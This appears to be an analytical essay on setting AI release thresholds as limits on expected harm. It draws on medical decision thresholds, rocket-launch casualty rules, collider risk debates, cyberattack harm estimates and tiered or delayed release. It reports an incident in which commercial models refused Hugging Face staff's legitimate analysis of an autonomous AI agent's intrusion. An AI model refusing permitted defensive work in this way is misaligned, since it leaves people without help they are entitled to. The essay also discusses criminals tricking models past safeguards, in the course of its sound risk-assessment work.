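The fourth view keeps thresholds but writes them as limits on expected harm. Its supporters argue that every well-chosen threshold already depends on an estimate of how large the harm would be. If a company leaves this estimate unstated, it still relies on it, but nobody else can check or correct it. The mathematics comes from medicine.

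### How severity determines a threshold

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease in question. In the 1970s two of them, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, calculated how probable the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Treatment brings a gain if the patient is ill and a loss if the patient is healthy. If p is the probability of disease, treating is better when p × gain is larger than (1 − p) × loss, which is true when

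p > loss / (gain + loss)

If the gain is nine times the loss, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

For a release, p is the probability of harm. Let B be the net gain if no harm occurs and L the net loss if it does. On average, releasing the model brings (1 − p) × B − p × L, which is positive when

p < B / (B + L)

The inequality is reversed because a doctor acts when the probability is high enough, while a developer acts when it is low enough.

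In the running example, the developer gets a benefit of 100 whether or not the harm occurs, so L is the size of the harm, H, minus 100.

| Size of harm (H) | Net loss if harm occurs (L) | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

In every row, the acceptable probability times H equals 100, which is the benefit of the release. A single limit of 100 on expected harm can therefore replace the four limits on probability.

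The formula can also be used to find the size of loss that a threshold implies. A developer that refuses any release with more than a 1% chance of harm is acting as if the loss would be 99 times the gain, whether or not anyone at the company has estimated either. The same calculation applies to capability thresholds. In the invented example from the previous section, a company allowed a release to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by up to 0.2 percentage points, and therefore set its capability threshold at 3% of novices completing the laboratory work. If the release is worth $10 billion a year, that limit is the break-even point only if an epidemic would cost $5 trillion, which is about 560,000 deaths at $9 million each. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths, the limit would fall to 0.044 percentage points and the capability threshold to about 1.4%.

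People who prefer capability thresholds can accept all of this, and Koessler and colleagues do recommend deriving those thresholds from limits on risk. A threshold can also imply a figure that the company never estimated. A company that copies a competitor's threshold adopts the competitor's ratio of loss to gain without learning anything about the harm. But critics can calculate the ratio and ask whether the company believes it.

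Medicine has unexplained thresholds too. Many guidelines on blood clots call a patient's five-year risk of another clot high if it is above 30%, intermediate if it is 15%, and low if it is 3% or less, and Djulbegovic and colleagues find it unclear how anyone calculated these figures. Their own formula sets the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, it would be worth taking when the risk of another clot was above 2.5%. A patient who minded the bleeding twice as much as a clot should take it only if that risk was above 5%. Similarly, a society that gave harm to bystanders twice the weight of benefits to customers would halve the developer's limit from 10% to 5%. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about values as well as an estimate of severity.

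Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the original model widely because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. One cause they suggest is double counting, where the same event defines both the disease and the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A developer could make a similar mistake by using expected harm where the formula calls for severity. For example, a 1% chance of a harm of 10,000 is an expected harm of 100. Multiplying that by 1% again gives 1, so the developer would understate the expected harm of a release at the break-even point by a factor of 100.

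Severity also affects when a test is worth running. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should order a test above the lower one and treat without testing above the higher one. Suppose a test costs a developer 2, catches 90% of the models that would cause the harm and clears 90% of those that would not. If H is 1,000, the developer should release without testing when the chance of harm is below 1.5%, test between 1.5% and 49%, and withhold without testing above 49%. If H is 10,000, the developer should test between 0.13% and 8%, and withhold without testing above 8%.

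### Casualty limits for rocket launches

US rules for commercial space launches limit expected harm directly. *Safety criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a launch only if the expected number of public casualties (deaths or serious injuries) is at most 0.0001. At that limit, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. Each individual's chance of becoming a casualty must also be at most one in a million.

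Applying the first limit requires an estimate of the size of the harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, requires a single total of expected casualties from three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. It adopted this requirement for all launches in 2016. In a hypothetical launch, the rocket has a 2% chance of breaking up where its debris would cause 0.003 casualties on average, so debris adds 0.00006 to the total. If toxic gas adds 0.00005 and blast adds 0.00003, the total is 0.00014.

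A launch with an estimated expected harm of 0.00014 can go ahead under a limit of 0.0001, because FAA (2014) proposed expressing the limit with only one significant digit, and 0.00014 rounds to 0.0001. A limit on expected harm can therefore work with fairly coarse estimates, as long as everyone knows how coarse they are.

The launch rules also limit severity separately. An operator must guard against rare failures that could hurt many people. One way is to show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. Another is to use a system that can abort the flight. The requirements for that system depend on the same estimate, and they differ between failures that would cause 0.001 to 0.01 casualties and those that would cause more. An AI developer could similarly use an estimate of severity to decide how reliable a filter has to be.

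With a numerical limit, it also matters what the total covers. An orbital mission gets one allowance of 0.0001 for the launch and another for reentry. Some flights of SpaceX's Starship stop just short of orbit and count as suborbital, so a single allowance has to cover both phases. SpaceX asked the FAA to lift the limit for these flights, and the FAA then published a notice of waiver. AI regulators would have to decide whether a limit applied to each model, each company or each year. With a limit of 50 per model, for example, a company could release ten models with a total expected harm of 500.

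The casualty limit is the same however valuable the launch is. A fixed cap like this can produce the inconsistency that Abrahamsen and Aven found in other risk limits. A cap that varied with the benefit would avoid the problem, but applying it would amount to calculating each release's expected net benefit, and a developer could no longer commit to a figure in advance.

Regulators do not always require the full calculation. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes a proposal for vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. Operators could show that the vehicle would break into pieces small enough to make multiple casualties from one event unlikely, instead of calculating the casualties from each possible failure. The FAA expects this to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. This test is much like a capability threshold,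 but it is safe only because the operator must still meet the limit on total expected casualties.

Launch operators can estimate casualties because they know where people live and how debris falls. The rules require their methods to give results at least as cautious as those from past accidents, tests or other valid benchmarks. AI developers have no comparable record for the worst harms.

### Kent's objection to a "safe" probability

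In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) showed how multiplying a tiny probability by the number of people at risk can change a verdict. His case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, built to smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it had consumed the Earth.

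Two groups of physicists argued against this, partly from evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon survives and stars are not disappearing at an unusual rate. From this the physicists calculated upper bounds on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions. For the same population, the highest allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of its paper, that group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed such descriptions after Kent criticized them.

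Kent then asked how many deaths people would accept if the experiment were certain to cause them. Kent guessed that most people would say fewer than about ten, and thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. If people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the first group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But someone who rejects the multiplication altogether has no reason to demand a lower probability for the end of the world than for a single death.

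The figure of 120 is an upper bound drawn from this evidence from nature, not an estimate of how many people the collider would kill. If current physics is right, the true figure is zero. Kent accepts this and claims only that the bounds alone were not enough reassurance. An upper bound is enough to show safety only if it is below the acceptable limit. Otherwise the case for safety has to rest on something else, here theoretical arguments that such particles do not exist.

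Kent's calculation also leaves out the benefits of the experiment. At $9 million a death, 120 deaths come to about $1.1 billion, so a collider would pass a strict comparison of benefits and harms if its discoveries were worth more than that. Kent replies that people would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths even with the benefits in mind. If so, they are applying a stricter standard than expected net benefit. Kent concedes that an argument from benefits might justify the experiment, but anyone making it would have to admit that the risk was not negligible.

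The acceptable limit also depends on what people count as harm. British policy on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with this policy, the yearly chance of killing everyone should be below 1 in 10^15. Counting the future generations who would never live makes the limit ten million times stricter.

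A limit this strict may be impossible to verify. The chance of destroying the Earth must be under 1 in 6 billion even to keep expected deaths below one. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the argument is meant to exclude a global catastrophe. A safety argument with that chance of being wrong cannot by itself show that the chance of catastrophe is thousands of times smaller.

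People under pressure to give a number may also invent one. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the figure of three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

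Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits beforehand, researching well in advance whether an experiment can meet them, and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. This is close to the fourth view of AI thresholds, since the limits would reflect the size of the catastrophe and would be set before anyone wanted an exception.

### A limit on expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They want a common minimum standard for companies whose thresholds are hard to compare. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the company's High threshold and triggered safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on a test of cyberattack ability, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Stating thresholds as expected harm would give both companies the same unit.

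Anterola and colleagues calculate the added harm from each type of attack using the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for downloadable weights.

For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues use an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure.

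Attackers, for instance, make 80 million phishing and account takeover attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. The paper assumes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the model adds 5,000 attempts, each with a 60% chance of costing the victim $4 million, for another $12 billion. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten tries.

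The added harm from public access is $67.9 billion a year across all ten types. The table shows how this figure changes with the release condition and the baseline.

| Release condition | Added harm a year, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
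| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The corresponding figure is 7.4% with the low baseline and 0.74% with the high one. With a target like this, auditors can check how many criminals get past the vetting, take over approved accounts or trick the model into helping. The paper does not establish that any existing program for vetted users meets the target.

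### Testing the estimate

Most of the numbers in this calculation are assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the exposure factors. They describe the results as illustrations and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation. Their firmest conclusion is that expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. Their conclusion about vetted users depends almost entirely on the exposure factors, which nobody has measured.

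The total also depends little on the ability that the simulated attack measures. A model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion under the same assumptions, because most of the harm comes from phishing, scams and simple malware. The estimate for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten tries, is $55.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to models well below the level of ability that prompted the concern. If such models are already public, the marginal risk of Mythos Preview is closer to $18 billion, and cutting exposure to 5.6% would meet the limit.

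In the same paper, Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% figure. They acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it. Using the lower rate reduces the estimated harm from sophisticated attacks on large companies from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still more than the benchmark.

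Other choices could make the total too low. The $19.2 billion for phishing includes only the new attempts. If the people behind the existing 80 million attempts also used the model and raised their success rate from 10% to 12%, they would add another $16 billion. Anterola and colleagues also note that automated attacks could increase by far more than the 20% they assume.

However, the paper's estimate leaves out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defenders prevented three quarters of the added harm from simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Defenders could also use the model against existing cybercrime, and preventing 14% of the $500 billion baseline would cancel the added harm. The $67.9 billion figure alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the release would increase or reduce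 cybercrime overall.

The $1 billion benchmark is harder to defend than the estimate. SB 53 applies its figure to property damage from a single incident, while the paper's total is the sum of a year's crimes, most of them far smaller. The baseline also includes what organizations spend on defense. Anterola and colleagues recognize the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. But a limit on expected harm needs a reason for its level, and Pauker and Kassirer's formula bases that level on the benefit. A $1 billion limit would block public access even if it brought benefits of $80 billion a year, for an expected net benefit of $67.9 billion. People might still want the lower limit because the victims of cybercrime are mostly not the ones who benefit, but they would have to make that argument.

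For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues give no estimate of total harm. They found no modern record of successful sophisticated attacks from which to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many would die. No existing test both covers the whole process and meets their standards for reliability. They conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical limit, and they list what researchers would have to measure first. Greenblatt and Righetti do give figures for the same danger, but Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year is so wide that the same model could fall above or below most limits. The method therefore produces its clearest results for frequent, relatively small crimes and no usable result for biological weapons, which could kill the most people.

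For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold on the speed of progress rather than on expected harm. The threshold is five times the past trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend.

Even Anterola and colleagues' cyber threshold is a test of ability. In its lowest form, it requires stronger safeguards for a model that can complete the simulated attack at all within a set computing budget. They write that they would keep this trigger even if they revised the dollar figures, because models had moved from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. They use expected harm to explain why the change matters and which release conditions need scrutiny, and leave the release decision to a broader assessment. In practice, this is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

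The trigger also has a statistical weakness. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten tries, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten tries. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of tries, and how many are worth running depends on how much harm a missed model could do.

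### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, treat estimates of harm as an important basis for thresholds, but not the only one. They observe that capability thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. They advise companies and governments to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm and decide which combinations are intolerable. If the limit were one expected death a year, for example, a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing 100 people would reach it, as would a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000.

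But Raman and colleagues doubt that estimates can always supply a clear line. They expect estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe to rest on debatable assumptions and to have a very broad range of plausible values. They therefore recommend adding qualitative assessments and consulting many groups, including some outside industry and government. They also cover harms that Anterola and colleagues leave out, such as discrimination, deception and unwelcome changes in a society's values. Some of these have no obvious unit, so a company could not simply add them to the deaths and dollars from other dangers. A limit on expected harm that covered only the measurable dangers would encourage developers to neglect the rest.

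Raman and colleagues prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon to waiting for better evidence, and they advise leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. This margin can block releases that would do more good than harm, and the loss grows with the uncertainty. Suppose a release has a benefit of 100 and an estimated expected harm of 15, but the true expected harm could be ten times higher or lower. A developer that released the model only if the top of that range was below the benefit would withhold it, because the top is 150, and would give up an expected net benefit of 85. If better evidence narrowed the range to a factor of five, the top would fall to 75 and the developer could release the model.

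## Whether release is a yes-or-no choice

The argument that only the sign matters assumes that the developer can only release the model or withhold it, as in the running example so far. If there is a third option, a positive sign shows only that releasing the model is better than withholding it.

Developers already use more than two options. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June 2026 launch of one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older and less capable model answered questions on some sensitive topics. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, without some of these safeguards. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organization doing beneficial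 work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted form.

### Three options instead of two

Let h be the expected harm of a full release, so that a full release is worth 100 − h. Suppose the developer could instead restrict the model to vetted users, which would keep 60 of the 100 units of benefit and a fifth of the harm. Restricted release is then worth 60 − 0.2h, and withholding is still worth 0.

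| Expected harm of full release (h) | Full release | Restricted release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +80 | +56 | Full release |
| 70 | +30 | +46 | Restricted release |
| 150 | −50 | +30 | Restricted release |
| 400 | −300 | −20 | Withhold |

Full release is best when h is below 50, restricted release when h is between 50 and 300, and withholding when h is above 300. A developer that checked only whether full release had a net benefit would make two kinds of mistake. When h is 70, it would release the model fully for a gain of 30, although restricted release would bring 46. When h is 150, it would withhold the model, although restricted release would bring a gain of 30.

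The third option also makes estimates more valuable. Suppose h is equally likely to be 20 or 80. Full release has a positive net value either way, so learning h would not help a developer with only two options. With three options, full and restricted release are each worth 50 on average. A developer that knew h would choose full release at 20 and restricted release at 80, for an average of 62. The information is therefore worth the difference, 12.

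Someone who holds the sign-only view could answer that the developer still needs only the sign of the difference between the two best options, which here is 40 − 0.8h. This is correct, but the 40 and the 0.8 are estimates of how much benefit a restriction gives up and how much of the harm it prevents. Greenblatt's assessment of open weights was a comparison of this kind, since the alternative was the same model on the developer's servers.

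A restriction is worth considering only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. If vetting kept 30% of the benefit and 40% of the harm, restricted release would not be the best option at any value of h. Anterola and colleagues' estimates for cyberattacks suggest that restrictions can remove nearly all the harm if they keep criminals out, but the estimates do not include the benefits lost.

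### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines how restricting access to a model affects different groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute, another model good enough for the same purpose. They might steal one, build one, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or download a foreign one. Defenders, such as small organizations and volunteers who maintain software, often lack these options. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it.

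Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. If the yearly rate is λ, the group waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). With a discount rate of ρ, which gives less weight to later years, the group's expected time with a substitute is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted time with the ability rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. A restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with the ability than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In the paper's illustrative baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. At a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.1 discounted years with the ability and defenders about 1.9.

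A second proposition is that immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) for a group by time t, where q is what the model is worth to a group that has it and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would not otherwise have found a substitute by then. At the baseline rates, with q equal to 1 for every group, release adds 0.39 after one year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. It adds nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, because they had almost no chance of finding a substitute.

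Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, but opportunists gain most, so whether the result favors release depends on how much damage opportunists do. The order can also change with the rate at which each group finds substitutes. If the rate is 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for the adversaries as for the defenders.

An incident in July 2026 showed how a restriction can hinder defenders. After an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

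### Equal abilities, different releases

Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because the right kind of release can differ between two equally capable models. Suppose two models have the same test scores, so a threshold based on those scores would treat them alike, and releasing either would bring a benefit of 100. Releasing the first would add an expected harm of 70. Before the second is released, criminals steal a comparable model that would cause 50 of the same 70 in harm anyway. Defenders cannot use the stolen copy, so the release would still bring its full benefit. The second release therefore adds an expected harm of only 20, and the developer should restrict the first model and release the second fully.

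A company can account for substitutes when it sets a threshold, as OpenAI does by asking whether a danger is "net new". But substitutes can appear quickly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns that this lag is not the same as the time any particular attacker needs. Kimi K3's weights can be downloaded, for example, but Moonshot, its developer, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips.

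### Four policies, each best under some conditions

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The model adds up the discounted benefits and harms of each, plus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights but the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

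At the baseline, early access for defenders scores best, at −1.07, just ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. All four scores are negative partly because they include harm that would occur even if nobody had the model, so their signs don't help in choosing among the options.

Commey then varies 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations.

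| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse; many defenders who make good use of access |
| Defenders first, then public release | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but broad access still valuable |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse; adversaries slow to find substitutes |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | Very little misuse for safeguards to deter |

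These shares describe ranges that Commey chose to illustrate competing effects and are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rises from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones. The ranges deliberately include values on both sides of the main switching points, so it is unsurprising that each policy comes out best in some cases. The exercise is more informative about which inputs matter. The benefits of wider access and the chance of a serious failure at the provider affect the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution, which gets most of the attention in arguments about withholding.

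Landolt and colleagues find stronger support for giving defenders a head start. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model speeds both up, but the attacker still finishes first. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations. The best head start was 168 days for the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in a game with two software flaws.

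That result assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the head start ends. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, some attackers might have an equivalent model before the 168 days are over. The estimates of what each model can do come from five simulated experts, all played by the same language model.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends:

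μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying, λ is the adversaries' rate of substitution, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With a one-year head start and the baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), the chance is about 70%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only slightly. A developer that knew only that its model had crossed a cyber threshold could not tell these cases apart.

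### Waiting before an irreversible step

A developer can also put off the decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity, even for someone with no aversion to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. In each of two periods, a decision maker chooses whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, and by the second period the decision maker will have learned what each use is worth. They can act on that knowledge only if they preserved the land in the first period, because they can then still choose either use.

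Developing now therefore has an extra cost, which economists call quasi-option value. It equals the expected value of choosing after the facts are known, minus the value of choosing on present expectations:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where each term refers to the second period and E means the expected value. The result is never negative, because a person who learns the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

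Published weights are permanent in the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such weights come with "no undo button". By contrast, The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export-control order.

Suppose publishing the weights is worth 100 − h over two equal periods, and h is equally likely to be 20 or 160. The average h is 90, so publishing now is worth +10 on average. By the second period the developer will know h. If it has waited, publishing then is worth half of 100 − h, which is +40 if h is 20 and −30 if h is 160.

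| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait, then publish only if h is 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Offer the model on servers now, withdraw it if h is 160 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Publishing now has a positive net value but is the worst of the three plans. The quasi-option value is 15, because choosing after learning is worth 20 in the second period and choosing beforehand is worth 5. Offering the model on servers is also worth 15 more than publishing the weights. The example gives both forms of access the same benefits and harms to isolate the effect of being able to withdraw the model. In reality, server access would probably have less of each.

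Irreversibility does not always mean that the developer should wait. If the higher figure for h were 120 instead of 160, publishing now would be worth 30 and waiting only 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the original argument allowed for this, since irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits. Waiting becomes better once the higher figure passes 140, but publishing now is still worth more than zero until the figure reaches 180. The developer needs to know roughly how bad the bad case is to tell whether it falls between 140 and 180.

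Delay is also useless if the developer learns nothing from it; in the example, waiting would then be worth only 5. Even where people do learn, the gain may be modest. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting to learn justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how much the forests were worth.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when, for example, people must drill exploratory wells to find out whether an area has oil. They contrast this with research on the medicinal uses of wild plants, which can be done without developing the land. AI developers face both situations. They can test before release whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but they may not find out how criminals would use it until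 people have access. Server access then has a further advantage over waiting, because the developer can learn how people use the model and still withdraw it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who learns in both ways while a company expands a technology that nobody can scale back. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand in each period and is adjusted as evidence arrives. For AI, a regulator might allow 1,000 vetted users at first and a million later if little harm followed. But to calculate the best cap, the regulator needs to know how much society would gain or lose at each scale.

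### A separate threshold for each release condition

Supporters of fixed thresholds can reasonably reply that a framework can attach a different threshold to each release condition, which turns the choice back into a series of yes-or-no tests. In the three-option example, the developer first asks whether h is below 50 and, if so, releases the model fully. If not, it asks whether h is below 300, then restricts the model if it is and withholds the model if it isn't. A developer that was sure h lay between 60 and 250 would restrict the model without needing a better estimate.

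Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of this kind for open weights, in which developers share a model more openly as they demonstrate that it is safe. Company frameworks are already partly tiered. OpenAI, for example, allows the release of a High model with adequate safeguards, so crossing that threshold changes how a model can be released but does not rule out release. Landolt and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that existing frameworks cover only whether to deploy, though they are right that the frameworks do not specify how long defenders should have a model before others do.

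The reply works only if the thresholds are in the right places. A natural approach is to ask of each release condition whether its risks are acceptable given its benefits, starting with the most open. In the example, full release passes this test until h reaches 100, because its expected net benefit is positive until then. Between 50 and 100 the developer would release the model fully and never consider the restricted form, which would have been better by up to 40. Each threshold has to mark the point where the next option becomes better, which is

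h = benefit lost by moving to the stricter option / share of harm the move prevents

where h is still the expected harm of a full release. Moving from full to restricted release loses 40 and prevents 80% of the harm, so the threshold is 40/0.8, or 50. Moving from restricted release to withholding loses the remaining 60 and prevents the remaining 20%, so the threshold is 60/0.2, or 300. Both are sensitive to how well the restriction works.

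| What restricted release keeps | Full release is best below | Withholding is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of the benefit, 20% of the harm | 50 | 300 |
| 80 of the benefit, 20% of the harm | 25 | 400 |
| 60 of the benefit, 50% of the harm | 80 | 120 |

To use capability thresholds instead, the company would also have to work out what level of ability corresponds to each value of h. So layered thresholds can let people make a release decision without producing a precise estimate, but whoever sets the thresholds has to estimate benefit and harm for every release condition.

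Commey lists six quantities that such a comparison needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute;
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers would act only if the model were public, and how much harm they would do;
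- how much extra protection comes from letting many defenders take part, and whether attack or defense is cheaper;
- how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception.

Some effects of a release decision would be easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. A company that gives defenders early access can record how many of them deploy a patch and how quickly, and a provider can count the legitimate requests it refuses. The number of attackers who would act only if a model were public is much harder to find out in advance.

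The answers will also change after the company has set its thresholds. Commey recommends reviewing a release decision when new foreign weights appear, models become much cheaper to run, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. Suppose a developer has restricted a model with an h of 150, and criminals then start buying access from vetted users, so the restriction lets through half the harm instead of a fifth. Restricted release would now be worth −15, and the developer should withdraw the model, even though its abilities and test scores have not changed.

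## How accurately harm from a release can be estimated

An estimate of harm is accurate enough for a release decision if all its plausible values support the same choice. In the three-option example, full release is best when its expected harm, h, is below 50. An estimate of 2 that could be wrong by a factor of 20 is therefore accurate enough, because h is at most 40. An estimate of 45 that could be wrong by a fifth is not, because h could be above 50. Estimates of biological dangers often have ranges in which the highest value is hundreds or thousands of times the lowest, so they can settle a decision only when the harm is far from a threshold.

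### Building an estimate from its parts

There is little record of harm caused with AI, so analysts break each danger into parts and estimate the parts separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for doing this:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the standard categories give 560 combinations, and the analysts keep a small, representative set.
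2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
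6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times over and multiply them, which gives a distribution for the total harm.

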